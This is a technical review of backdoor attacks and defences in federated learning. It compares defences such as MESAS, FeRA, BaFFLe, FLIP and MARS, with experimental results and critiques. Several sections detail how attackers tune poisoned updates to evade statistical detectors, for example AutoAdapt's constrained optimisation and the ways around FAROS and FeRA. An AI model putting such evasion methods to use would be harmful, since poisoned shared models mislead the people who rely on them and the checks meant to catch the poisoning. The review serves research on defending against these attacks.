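Backdoors sometimes depend on a few layers. In *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) identify these layers by training one honest and one backdoored copy of a model and swapping layers between them. They count a layer as important if replacing it in the backdoored copy with its honest counterpart greatly reduces the attack's success. Their attack changes only the important layers. The other layers come from an average of updates that the compromised clients trained honestly, which should look more typical than a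 single honest update.

The experiments used 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and the server picked 10 clients per round. Against FLAME, with ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for ordinary data poisoning and 3.9% for a distributed backdoor attack. Against Multi-Krum, with the larger VGG-19 network, it succeeded 88.1% of the time, compared with 56.8% for an older attack on selected layers by Zhuang and colleagues.

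Foroughi and colleagues chose the attack's settings using ResNet-18 and FLAME, so the 97.0% figure was measured under conditions that favour the attack. They report that the attack itself has little effect on accuracy, but clean accuracy in that test was only 72.2%. Wan and colleagues measured about 85% with the same type of network, dataset and defence.

Another attack works on an even smaller scale, reversing the signs of a small proportion of the model's parameters and adjusting the trigger to suit them. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that this attack, F3BA, evaded the defences in most tests.

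Defenders could check each layer separately, and the detector by Mi and colleagues already does something similar with smaller fragments. But each extra check may reject more honest clients. If a server runs 60 independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of honest updates, it will flag about 45% of honest clients at least once.

Attackers could respond by spreading the change more thinly. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every parameter has the same total length as the shift in the example, and it raises the figure for each layer by only 4%. But if only certain layers can carry the backdoor effectively, spreading the change out will weaken the backdoor. Checks on individual layers could therefore make an attack harder even if the attacker knows about them.

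### Making feedback less useful

Keeping the rule and its thresholds secret is the simplest precaution, but it isn't enough alone, because 3DFed and McGaughey's attack are both designed for servers that do this. A server could also vary its thresholds, delay the effect of updates, or use rules that don't accept or reject whole updates.

If the server randomized its acceptance threshold, attackers would have to repeat their tests. Suppose it accepts one version of an update 70% of the time and another 50% of the time. An attacker would need roughly 90 attempts with each to tell reliably which is accepted more often. If each client takes part once every hundred rounds, a lone attacker would need years to finish, though an attacker with many clients could run the tests in parallel. The server would also reject more honest clients whenever the random threshold was stricter.

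If the server waits several rounds before adding an update, the attacker can't easily tell which update caused a change in the model. The attacker could get around this by marking each update with a different indicator. The delay would also leave honest clients training on a model that lacks the latest improvements, which would probably slow learning.

McGaughey's experiments provide some evidence for using rules that don't select clients. With the median and trimmed mean, an update can influence some parameters and not others, and the attacker's classifier could not make strong predictions about whether the backdoor had got through. Adaptation didn't help the attacker against these rules on Fashion-MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it raised the backdoor's success rate by only 11 to 14 percentage points. But neither rule stopped the backdoor completely, and both were worse than Krum at stopping ordinary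 poisoning.

Noise should also make the feedback less reliable, but 3DFed succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10 despite the small amount that FLAME adds. McGaughey and colleagues kept each rule's settings fixed throughout training, so their results give little evidence about random thresholds. Disrupting the feedback wouldn't stop CerP or DarkFed, since neither depends on finding out whether the server accepted an update.

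## 2023 to 2026: checking several statistics at once

Making an update look normal on one statistic can make it look abnormal on another. A server could therefore combine checks that conflict in this way, so that no update with a working backdoor passes them all. This is the best argument for continuing to rely on statistics, even though attackers can imitate many of them separately.

### When two checks exclude a backdoor

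Suppose an update has two parameters, honest updates point roughly along (10, 0), and the backdoor works only if the second parameter is at least 2. The server accepts an update if its length is at most 10 and it points within 10 degrees of the honest direction.

| Update | Length | Angle | Length check | Direction check | Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 2) | 2.0 | 90° | passes | fails | works |
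| (15, 2) | 15.1 | 7.6° | fails | passes | works |
| (9.8, 1.7) | 9.9 | 9.8° | passes | passes | too weak |

An update that passes both checks can have a second number of at most 10 × sin 10°, or 1.74. Each check alone lets some working backdoors through, but the two together block them all. If the clients' data differ so much that the server has to accept angles of up to 15 degrees, the maximum rises to 2.59 and a working backdoor can pass both checks.

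In general, let $A_1, \dots, A_k$ be the sets of updates that the individual checks accept, and let $B$ be the set of updates that carry a working backdoor. The checks exclude the backdoor if

$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_k \cap B = \varnothing .$$

An extra check helps only if it removes backdoored updates that pass the other checks. If it mostly repeats an existing check, the server excludes more honest clients for little gain. The attacker may also have many rounds. An update of (9.8, 1.7) is too weak to plant the backdoor in one round, but sending it repeatedly could work if honest training doesn't undo its effect, as with Wang's rare inputs.

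### MESAS and the strong adaptive attacker

Krauß and Dmitrienko designed MESAS, short for Metric-Cascades, to create this kind of conflict. They found no earlier defence that had been tested against an attacker imitating several statistics at once, so they defined this stronger attacker to test MESAS.

Bagdasaryan's penalised loss can include one penalty for each statistic, but the penalties may differ enormously in size. If the main loss is 10 and two penalties are 1 and 0.0001, training practically ignores the smaller penalty. The strong adaptive attacker therefore rescales every term once, to match the largest:

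$$L = \alpha L_{\text{main}} + (1-\alpha)(\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \dots) .$$

In this example $\lambda_1$ is 10 and $\lambda_2$ is 100,000. The attacker, who knows the server's code, can also train a benign model and copy some of its parameters, such as the whole last layer, into the poisoned one.

MESAS measures six properties, four of which Krauß and Dmitrienko believe no earlier defence had used (COUNT, VAR, MIN and MAX):

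| Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| COS | Cosine distance between the client's model and the current shared model |
| EUCL | Length of the update |
| COUNT | Number of parameters that increased |
| VAR | Variance of the submitted model's parameters |
| MIN | Smallest change to any parameter that changed at all |
| MAX | Largest change to any parameter |

An attacker who rescales an update to correct EUCL also changes COS. An attacker who corrects COS may reach the same angle on the wrong side of the shared model, which changes COUNT. The server computes each metric for the whole model and for every layer, so it can also detect a backdoor confined to a few layers.

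For each metric, the server then checks whether the clients' values spread evenly around their median. Suppose nine clients send updates with lengths 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 17, 17, 18 and 18, and the last four are malicious. The median is 12, and the values below it are 2.5 away on average, while the malicious values above it are 5.5 away. MESAS compares the two sides with three standard statistical tests, which look for differences in mean, variance and overall distribution. It also looks for single values more than three standard deviations from the mean.

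If a test is significant, the server splits the values into two clusters and rejects the clients in the smaller one, here the four attackers. After checking all the metrics, it repeats the process with the remaining clients until no test is significant. This lets it remove several different attacks in one round.

### What MESAS stopped

The main experiments trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 9 of them malicious. The table gives attack success rates. In the second column, the attacker also increased the share of poisoned images from 10% to 30%.

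| Defence | Basic attack | Last layer copied from an honest model | Length matched to honest updates | Very uneven data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.9% | 63.5% | 83.7% | 77.4% |
| Simple clustering | 74.6% | 88.4% | 85.6% | 85.3% |
| FoolsGold | 1.9% | 63.5% | 1.9% | 76.0% |
| Krum | 83.5% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.1% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Clipping | 42.8% | 63.5% | 83.7% | 75.6% |
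| Clipping and noise | 60.7% | 75.7% | 90.4% | 64.3% |
| FLAME | 79.2% | 88.8% | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.1% | 65.4% | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Median | 44.6% | 60.3% | 74.8% | 52.8% |
| FLTrust | 23.1% | 45.5% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| MESAS | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Krauß and Dmitrienko count an attack as successful above 60%, and by that standard every defence except MESAS fails in at least one column. They say they circumvented nine existing defences, although their results cover the ten listed here.

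The FoolsGold results show most clearly that adaptation matters. FoolsGold stopped the basic attack, but it examines only the last layer, so it missed the attack that copied an honest last layer. Krum, FLAME and simple clustering had already failed against the basic attack, probably because 45% of the clients were malicious. When the attacker matched the length of honest updates and there was no defence, clean accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 63.6% when only honest clients took part, and a developer would probably notice a drop that large.

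MESAS also kept five other kinds of backdoor below 4%, though two of them barely worked even without a defence. In a test on text, where the trigger was a sentence starting with "Hey!", it classified every client correctly.

MESAS sometimes rejected many honest clients. In one attack, the malicious clients added the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class, so all the labels were correct. MESAS stopped the attack but rejected 9 of the 11 honest clients. Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute this to an honest outlier in a setting where close to half the clients were malicious, and say they could not reproduce the situation on purpose.

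The defence took 24.37 seconds per round on average, compared with 7.92 for FLAME, 25.12 for FLTrust and 0.12 for plain averaging. That seems acceptable if clients need minutes to train, but these times are for only 20 clients.

### Uneven data and the choice of threshold

For the last column of the table, Krauß and Dmitrienko gave each client a random selection of classes in random amounts, so some clients had no examples of certain classes. They got similar results in the first round of training, and when 20 of 100 clients took part in each round. However, the model in the main test had a clean accuracy of only 37.5% under MESAS, and the attack appears to have been the basic, non-adaptive one.

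They argue that statistical tests adapt to the data better than fixed thresholds do, but the tests need a threshold too. A result counts as significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing such a large difference by chance, is below a set level. Krauß and Dmitrienko used three levels:

- 0.0001 for IID data
- 0.001 when each client's data are lopsided but the mixtures are similar
- 0.03 when the mixtures differ from client to client

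In the example with nine clients, the difference in means has a p-value of about 0.005. That is low enough for MESAS to reject the attackers at the loosest significance level, but not at the other two. To choose a level, the server has to know roughly how the clients' data are distributed, which federated learning is meant to keep private. Krauß and Dmitrienko call this choice the main limitation of MESAS and suggest automating it.

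The loosest significance level could also cause many false alarms. For a seven-layer network, the server computes six metrics for each layer and for the whole model, which gives 48 sets of values. It runs three tests on each set, or 144 in total. If all clients are honest and the tests behave ideally, about four of the 144 will be significant at the 0.03 level, and each will lead the server to exclude some honest clients from the round. At the 0.0001 level, a false alarm would occur about once in 70 rounds. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that applying MESAS in every round did not hinder training, so the practical effect may be smaller.

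### Did the attacker fail, or the optimiser?

Krauß and Dmitrienko also attacked MESAS themselves. They matched honest values of COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX, but VAR and COUNT still revealed the attack. They never matched COUNT, and they matched VAR in only a few experiments, where clean accuracy fell sharply.

One technical reason is that a penalty based on COUNT gives training no direction in which to adjust the parameters. Training calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, but COUNT depends only on whether a parameter went up or down, so a small change usually doesn't affect it.

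This makes COUNT awkward to optimise, but it doesn't prove that a backdoor must disturb it. An increase of 0.000001 counts the same as an increase of 0.1, so reversing many tiny changes could alter COUNT while hardly affecting the model's behaviour. The attacker would also have to keep the other metrics normal.

Attackers probably have a lot of room for such adjustments. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, while MESAS would check only 48 numbers in a seven-layer model. An attacker who had to match all 48 exactly could still change the model in almost 11 million independent directions. Whether any of these changes carries a strong enough backdoor has to be tested experimentally, and the result depends on how well the attacker searches.

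### AutoAdapt

*Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, published in 2024 by Krauß, König and colleagues, including both creators of MESAS, gives attackers a better way to search for updates that evade detection. The paper criticises the usual penalised loss because the attacker has to find a good penalty weight by trial and error. The loss also tends to pull a metric towards one value, when any value in the range seen in honest updates would do.

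Their method, AutoAdapt, treats the attack as a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_j(x) \le 0, \quad j = 1, \dots, m .$$

Here $x$ stands for the model's parameters, $f$ measures errors on ordinary and triggered examples, and each $h_j$ defines a constraint. To keep a metric $M$ between $a$ and $b$, the attacker imposes two constraints, $a - M(x) \le 0$ and $M(x) - b \le 0$. Colluding clients find $a$ and $b$ by training honest models, and two are enough to define the range.

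Suppose honest updates have lengths between 9 and 11. A poisoned update of length 9.7 is within this range, so AutoAdapt leaves its length alone and optimises for the backdoor. If the length rises above 11, AutoAdapt applies a penalty until it returns to the range. AutoAdapt adjusts the penalty's weight during training, so the attacker doesn't have to choose it.

Krauß and colleagues again used 9 malicious clients out of 20, with IID data, and trained the model to label green cars as birds. They tried to match cosine and Euclidean distance in every layer of ResNet-18, a total of 28 requirements. AutoAdapt met 26 of them and narrowly missed the other two, and the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time in the shared model. A conventional penalised loss left at least one layer looking unusual.

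AutoAdapt bypassed FoolsGold, Krum, Multi-Krum and simple clustering by cosine distance. These are fairly easy targets, since the MESAS experiments had already broken all four. Krauß and colleagues neither tested nor cited MESAS, so it is unknown whether AutoAdapt can defeat it.

The evidence they do give is mixed. When they used the conventional method to match cosine and Euclidean distance, the smallest and largest parameter changes became abnormal, which MIN and MAX would detect. AutoAdapt had milder side effects on other metrics, so the conflict between metrics that MESAS relies on may come partly from crude optimisation. But AutoAdapt needs each metric in a form that training can optimise. Krauß and colleagues acknowledge that this form can be very difficult to construct, and COUNT is an obvious example.

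AutoAdapt also tends to leave metrics at the edge of the permitted range. A server could look for values that bunch there, but the attacker could give each malicious client a slightly different range.

The method's main benefit may be for researchers who test defences. Krauß and colleagues report that it reduces the effort about 15-fold:

| Method | Time for one client |
| --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 10.87 seconds |
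| Penalised loss, one weight | 25.46 seconds |
| Penalised loss, nine trial weights | 229.11 seconds |
| AutoAdapt, requirements active for three of ten passes | 20.50 seconds |
| AutoAdapt, requirements active for one pass | 14.62 seconds |

The 15-fold speedup comes from comparing the shortest AutoAdapt run with all nine trials of the older method. Compared with a single trial, AutoAdapt is only 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. The comparison with nine trials is reasonable if the attacker has to run them all, but an attacker who already knows a good weight saves much less time.

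### More distances

Multi-Metrics, a defence from 2023, compares updates by Manhattan, Euclidean and cosine distance. According to *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the server adjusts the weight of each distance dynamically and aggregates updates only from the small group of clients it rates most trustworthy.

Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences in all parameters without squaring them. Using it alongside Euclidean distance helps to distinguish a change concentrated in a few parameters from one spread across many. If two updates differ by 1 in a single parameter, both distances are 1. If they differ by 0.01 in each of 10,000 parameters, the Euclidean distance is still 1 but the Manhattan distance is 100.

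Like the other distances, however, it is a proxy, because it doesn't measure what the change does. Fenaux and colleagues later broke Multi-Metrics with four malicious clients out of 20.

FAROS is designed to make an existing statistic more sensitive. It builds on Scope, a 2025 defence that exaggerates differences between updates before comparing their directions. After normalising the updates, the server raises the size of each number to a power $\varphi$ and keeps its sign. Suppose an honest update is (1, 0.5) and a malicious one is (0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8. With $\varphi = 3$ they become (1, 0.125) and (0.125, 1), and the similarity falls to about 0.25.

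Scope uses a fixed power, whereas FAROS sets a new one each round based on how much the updates' cosine distances from their average vary. Hu and colleagues treat low variation as a possible sign of a stealthy attack, so the server exaggerates the differences more. When the distances vary a lot, the server uses a power closer to 1 to avoid penalising honest clients with unusual data.

The server then forms a core group from the clients with the smallest total cosine distance to all the others, and accepts the clients closest to that group's average. This average depends less on any single client than the reference point in Scope, which starts from one client.

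Hu and colleagues modelled an adaptive attacker as one who adds a penalty for cosine distance and varies the penalty's weight. They tested three existing attacks: model replacement, Bagdasaryan's penalised attack, and Wang's attack on rare inputs with a limit on how far the model can move. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10, with 200 clients and 20 in each round.

| Defence | Model replacement | Penalised attack | Rare inputs |
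| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.2% | 13.9% | 63.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.9% | 26.8% | 56.7% |
| Scope | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| FAROS | 0.5% | 3.4% | 2.7% |

The improvement over Scope is small, and the paper's figures are inconsistent. For rare inputs on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate against FAROS is 4.67% in the text but 2.67% in the table. On EMNIST, the table has 16.12% for Scope and 3.78% for FAROS, but the text has 6.12% and 5.78%, which would make them almost equal. The penalised attack is also a weak test of adaptation here, because it succeeded only 13.9% of the time with no defence.

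An attack designed for FAROS might do better. Decoys like those in 3DFed could make the updates look more varied, so the server would exaggerate their differences less. Hu and colleagues mention 3DFed but did not test FAROS against it. The core group also shares Krum's weakness to the small shifts in "A Little Is Enough", since the server may choose the malicious updates as its reference. FAROS's sharper measure of direction is still a proxy for the backdoor.

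### FeRA: how a model reacts to images

*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) proposes a defence called FeRA, in which the server holds 64 images and runs every submitted model on them. For each image, the server records the model's activations (the numbers the network computes) in the layer just before the final classification. It subtracts the current shared model's activations for the same image, which leaves the change made by the client's training.

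Obioma and colleagues observed that these changes vary less from image to image in backdoored models than in honest ones. In the five directions of greatest variation, the variance was 68% lower on average. They attribute this to the attacker's need for a reliable trigger. Training on poisoned examples pushes many different images towards the same narrow set of activations, while honest clients' varied data changes the model in more varied ways.

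FeRA has six metrics, but two of them are combinations or rescalings of the others. The four separate measurements are the variance of the activation changes in their main direction, their total size, the model's cosine similarity to the shared model, and its highest similarity to any other client's model. The server uses them in two filters:

- The consistency filter flags a client that is in the lower half for activation change and for similarity to the shared model, and also in the top 40% for similarity to another client.
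- The norm-inflation filter flags a client whose activation variance is far above the median.

The server reduces flagged clients' updates to a tenth of their size instead of rejecting them. This limits the harm from false alarms, which the consistency filter will produce even when nobody is attacking. If the three rankings were unrelated, it would flag 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%, of honest clients.

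In the main test on CIFAR-10, with IID data and 10% of clients malicious, six attacks had an average success rate of 2.2% under FeRA, compared with 11.0% under FLTrust and 15.1% under FLAME. Clean accuracy was 87.4%, almost the same as without a defence.

The most informative result on adaptation comes from an attack called Anticipate, in which the attacker plans updates around what other clients are likely to do next. According to Obioma and colleagues, the attack adds variance that hides it from the consistency filter. With that filter alone, it succeeded 95.5% of the time. Adding the norm-inflation filter reduced this to 1.8%, because the attack had raised the variance too far.

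A backdoor therefore doesn't need low variance, and the defence depends on the two filters together leaving no usable gap. They do leave a gap if, for example, honest clients' variances have a median of 1 and typically differ from it by 0.2, because the standard setting then flags only values above 2.2 and the consistency filter mainly applies to values below 1. Anticipate's failure doesn't show how strong a backdoor could be if the attacker kept the variance between 1 and 2.2.

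The attacker could probably aim for that range without the server's 64 images by estimating the variance from other images. FeRA still held an attack called Neurotoxin to 3.6% when the server used CIFAR-100 images to check a CIFAR-10 model, which suggests that the choice of images matters little. If so, the defence is also easier to deploy.

Very uneven data weakened FeRA. When the Dirichlet parameter α was lowered from 0.2 to 0.1, the average success rate of eight attacks rose from 1.9% to 7.6%, and the strongest attack reached 18.7%. An honest client with data from few classes may also change its activations in a narrow way, which would make low variance a less reliable sign of an attack.

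FeRA examines how a model processes images, which is more closely related to the backdoor than what MESAS and FAROS measure. But the server doesn't have the trigger and uses ordinary images, so it measures only a side effect of the backdoor training, not the model's response to the trigger.

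## 2020 to 2026: testing a submitted model for the backdoor itself

A server that knew the trigger could add it to a few images, run each submitted model on them and see which models gave the attacker's output. Because only the attacker knows the trigger, defenders have to test for the backdoor in other ways. Some look for mistakes that a backdoor causes on ordinary inputs, or try to reconstruct the trigger. Others plant a harmless backdoor of their own, or calculate how strongly any trigger could affect a neuron.

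### Clients vote on the new model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, have clients test each new shared model on their own labelled data. The test uses only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation, unlike detectors that compare individual updates. A round of testing goes like this:

1. The server picks some clients at random, ten in the experiments, and sends them the new model and about 20 earlier ones that it accepted.
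2. For each class, a client measures how the errors changed from the previous model to the new one. It counts inputs from the class that the model mislabels, and inputs from other classes that the model wrongly assigns to it. Ten classes give 20 numbers.
3. The client compares these numbers with the changes between earlier models. It uses the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is relative to its neighbours, and votes to reject the model if the latest change is more isolated than recent ones were on average.
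4. If enough clients vote to reject, the server discards the round and goes back to the previous model.

Suppose a client has 200 images, 20 of them cars, and the number of mislabelled cars has never changed by more than one between models. If the new model mislabels six more cars, the client will probably vote against it, even if none of its cars has the trigger. The test relies on the tendency of a backdoor for cars in front of striped walls to affect some other cars too.

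Andreina and colleagues tested this backdoor on CIFAR-10, with a single client attacking by model replacement. No validating client had images with the trigger. When five of the ten votes were enough to reject a model, the clients caught every attack and rejected only 2% to 3% of clean models. A server testing alone on its own data also caught every attack, but rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. In a second test, on handwritten characters, the backdoor was easier to detect because it made the model mislabel an entire class.

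Malicious clients can vote too. If $n$ clients vote, $n_M$ of them are malicious, and a share $\rho$ of the honest ones fail to notice a backdoor, the defence needs

$$(1-\rho)(n-n_M) > n_M .$$

Otherwise, any vote threshold low enough for honest clients to reject a poisoned model would also let the attackers block clean ones. With ten voters and $\rho = 0.5$, the defence tolerates three malicious clients. This calculation excludes honest clients who reject clean models by mistake, so the real limit may be lower.

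An adaptive attacker can train the backdoored model to pass the same test on local data, but can't check how it behaves on other clients' data. When attackers trained their models this way, the voting clients missed 11% of attacks with one division of the data and none with two others. A server testing alone missed a third of the attacks with two of the three divisions. These rates are all multiples of one ninth, so each probably comes from only about nine attacks.

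The experiments also leave out an attacker who builds up the backdoor gradually. The clients compare each new model with recently accepted ones, so a slow enough change could become part of the baseline. A patch trigger might cause no extra errors on images without the patch. Andreina and colleagues designed this test for natural triggers and suggest that other triggers would need different tests. Sending the earlier models adds about 200 megabytes to each selected client's download, or about 20 with compression.

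### Clients reconstruct the trigger

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, also rely on honest clients, but use them to weaken the backdoor instead of voting on it. Each honest client searches for small patterns that would make the current model give a wrong label. The client changes an image $x$ to

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta ,$$

where the mask $m$ determines which pixels change and by how much, and $\delta$ contains the new colours. It then adjusts both to minimise

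$$L(M(x'), t) + \alpha\|m\| .$$

The first term is small when the model $M$ assigns the changed image to class $t$, and the second is small when the pattern covers little of the image. A backdoor lets an unusually small pattern change the model's output to the target class, so the search may find a pattern close to the attacker's patch.

The client adds the patterns it finds to copies of its images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on both the copies and the originals. Its update therefore teaches the shared model to ignore such patterns. The server accepts every client's update and needs no data of its own.

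The search takes a lot of computation because ten classes give 90 pairs of source and target class. FLIP first finds one general pattern for each target class and uses the results to choose which pairs to work on. A client needs images of a class to work on it, and FLIP requires more than five.

Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 against attackers who took part continuously. They report that attacks still succeeded 100% of the time in most cases under earlier defences, but only about 15% of the time under FLIP. The finished model also rejects inputs that it classifies with low confidence. This catches many triggered inputs, because training against the patterns lowers the model's confidence on them, but it could also reject unusual legitimate inputs.

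FLIP also comes with a proof that it reduces the attack's success if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. The proof covers a model with a single layer of weights, and a client can't check whether its reconstruction is close enough. The method assumes a fixed patch, so there is little reason to expect it to recover a natural trigger such as green paint.

### The server plants its own backdoor

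In BackdoorIndicator (2024), Songze Li and Yanbo Dai observed that a backdoor fades more slowly if someone later plants another one with the same target label. The server can use this effect to detect backdoors without knowing the attacker's trigger or target.

Before sending out the model, the server trains it to give chosen labels to images unrelated to the main task, such as traffic signs when the task is CIFAR-10. Honest training should gradually erase this planted task, but training a backdoor with one of the same labels should help preserve it. When the clients return their models, the server tests each one on the planted images. If accuracy for any label exceeds a threshold, the server rejects the client and treats that label as the attacker's target.

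*Coward* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, identifies a weakness in this test. Neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to arbitrary classes with high confidence. An honest client's model might therefore give many traffic signs the planted label for reasons unrelated to the planted task. The server would then measure high accuracy on that label and reject the honest client.

Wan and colleagues found that BackdoorIndicator caught 90% to 97.5% of malicious updates under model replacement but only 37.5% to 47.5% under CerP. They suggest that its creators had confirmed only that a model preserves the planted task when the backdoor is trained without camouflage. An attacker who keeps the model close to an honest one may also keep it from preserving that task.

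### Unlearning the main task

*Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (2024) proposes MASA, a defence in which the server damages a submitted model through unlearning and tests how the model behaves as this happens. Unlearning, the reverse of training, adjusts the model's parameters to increase its errors on ordinary examples.

The parameters that carry a backdoor are less active on ordinary inputs, so backdoored and honest models should respond differently to unlearning. Fenaux and colleagues explain that errors rise significantly more in the backdoored models. The server adds up each model's loss during unlearning and rejects models whose total deviates too far from the median.

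Honest models trained on different data may also respond differently to unlearning. MASA therefore first mixes each submitted model with information from all the others, which makes the honest ones more alike. The mixing presumably also dilutes the backdoor, so too much mixing could hide the difference the server needs to detect.

MASA needs a small set of clean examples for unlearning. Fenaux and colleagues point out that an attacker can run the same test on local data. They propose searching for the strongest malicious update that would still pass, but do not try this.

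The five defences need quite different kinds of data and access:

| Defence | Who runs the test | Data needed | Server must see individual updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaFFLe | Clients, and optionally the server | Labelled data that clients already have | No |
| FLIP | Clients, who train against likely triggers | Labelled data that clients already have | No |
| BackdoorIndicator | Server | Images unrelated to the task | Yes |
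| MASA | Server | A small clean dataset for the task | Yes |
| MARS | Server | None | Yes |

### MARS: how strongly a trigger could affect a neuron

A neuron is a unit that computes one of a network's internal numbers. Wan and colleagues define a neuron's backdoor energy as the average change in its output when the trigger is added to an ordinary input:

$$BE_k^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x))\big\| .$$

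Here $F_k^{(l)}$ is the output of neuron $k$ in layer $l$, $x$ is an ordinary input, and $\delta(x)$ is the same input with the trigger added. If a neuron outputs 1 and 3 for two ordinary photographs, and 7 and 9 for the same photographs with the trigger added, its backdoor energy is 6.

The server has neither the photographs nor the trigger, so MARS replaces this quantity with an upper limit. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two inputs. For the function $3x$, it is 3. A change in the image passes through one layer after another, and each layer can magnify it by at most its own constant, so

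$$BE_k^{(l)} \le \|f_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \; \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\|f^{(i)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \; \mathbb{E}_x\|x-\delta(x)\| .$$

If the trigger changes an image by 0.5, the first layer magnifies changes by at most 2, and a neuron in the second layer magnifies them by at most 3, then that neuron's backdoor energy is at most 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3.

The server still doesn't know the size of the trigger, the last factor in the formula. But this factor is the same for all neurons in a layer, and so is the product for the earlier layers, so Wan and colleagues drop both. They estimate a neuron's backdoor energy using only its own constant, $\|f_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}}$, which the server can calculate from the submitted parameters.

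The server then decides which clients to accept:

1. It calculates the constant for each neuron. To save time, it skips the fully connected layers, such as the final one that produces the classification.
2. It keeps the highest 5% in each layer, because Wan and colleagues expect only a few neurons to carry the backdoor, and joins them into one list per client.
3. It divides the lists into two groups using K-means.
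4. If the average lists of the two groups are very similar, it accepts everyone. Otherwise, it accepts the group with the lower energies.

Choosing the group with lower energies means that the server doesn't have to assume an honest majority.

### Why the grouping ignores order

The backdoor may settle in different neurons in different clients' models, so two malicious lists can contain similar numbers in a different order. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with three lists of five numbers. The first two stand for backdoored models and the third for an honest one:

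- L1 = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5)
- L2 = (5, 5, 3, 2, 2)
- L3 = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

They compare three measures of distance:

| Measure | L1 to L2, both malicious | L1 to L3 | L2 to L3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean distance | 6.16 | 5.48 | 6.16 |
| Cosine distance | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

A malicious list is closest to the honest one by both Euclidean and cosine distance. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one list would have to move to match those in the other, whatever their order. For lists of equal length, it is the average gap between corresponding values once both lists are sorted. L2 sorted is (2, 2, 3, 5, 5), which differs from L1 by 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the distance is 0.4.

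On CIFAR-10, the CerP attack succeeded 88.2% of the time when MARS used Euclidean distance, 82.1% with cosine distance and 10.0% with Wasserstein distance. The improvement with Wasserstein distance may come mainly from ignoring order, because sorting the lists first would reduce the Euclidean distance between L1 and L2 to 1.41 and leave the distance from L1 to L3 at 5.48.

### How MARS performed

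Wan and colleagues compared MARS with BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10, with 4 malicious clients among the 20 in each round. They tried two sets of unrelated images for BackdoorIndicator's planted task. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | BackdoorIndicator, traffic signs | BackdoorIndicator, CIFAR-100 images | MARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model replacement | 9.32% | 10.29% | 9.40% |
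| CerP | 71.94% | 71.98% | 10.03% |
| 3DFed | 96.65% | 97.93% | 9.86% |

A success rate near 10% here means there is practically no backdoor. Under 3DFed, MARS rejected every malicious update and no honest ones. BackdoorIndicator caught no attackers and rejected 17.5% or 53.75% of honest updates, depending on the planted images.

MARS handled uneven data much better than the other detectors in the study. Against 3DFed on CIFAR-10, it made no mistakes at any of the four levels of unevenness. It was also fairly quick, at 6.6 seconds per round.

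The tests beyond small images are less extensive. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, MARS reduced the success rate of model replacement from 98.5% to 0.1%, but Wan and colleagues could not get the 3DFed or CerP attacks to work. On film reviews, MARS caught every attacker, and the attack success rate was 57.9%, close to the 56.9% measured without an attack.

Another result suggests that high energy isn't unique to backdoors. FedCLP, an adaptation of an earlier method, uses almost the same constants to remove suspicious neurons from each submitted model. Against 3DFed on CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success to 7.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 69.3%, compared with 85.1% under MARS. Some of the removed neurons evidently helped classify clean inputs. MARS avoids this damage because it only compares energies between clients and removes no neurons.

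### What the estimate leaves out

Wan and colleagues' definition of backdoor energy depends on the trigger, but the server's estimate does not include it. For an ordinary neuron that adds up its weighted inputs, the Lipschitz constant is the Euclidean norm of its weights.

Dropping the product for the earlier layers is justified when comparing neurons within one layer of one model. But MARS compares different clients' models, and the product can differ between them:

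| | Neuron's own constant | Product for earlier layers | Both multiplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client A | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Client B | 3 | 5 | 15 |

MARS would consider A's neuron more suspicious, although a trigger of the same size could affect B's neuron almost twice as much.

The omission may not matter much in practice, because all clients start from the same model and train it only briefly. Including the product could even make the results worse, since the product of many layers' limits can be far larger than any change that occurs. But the theorem doesn't justify the comparison between clients, so the evidence for that comparison is experimental.

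The estimate can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a simple ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its estimated energy without changing any prediction. A measure of the backdoor itself would give both versions the same score.

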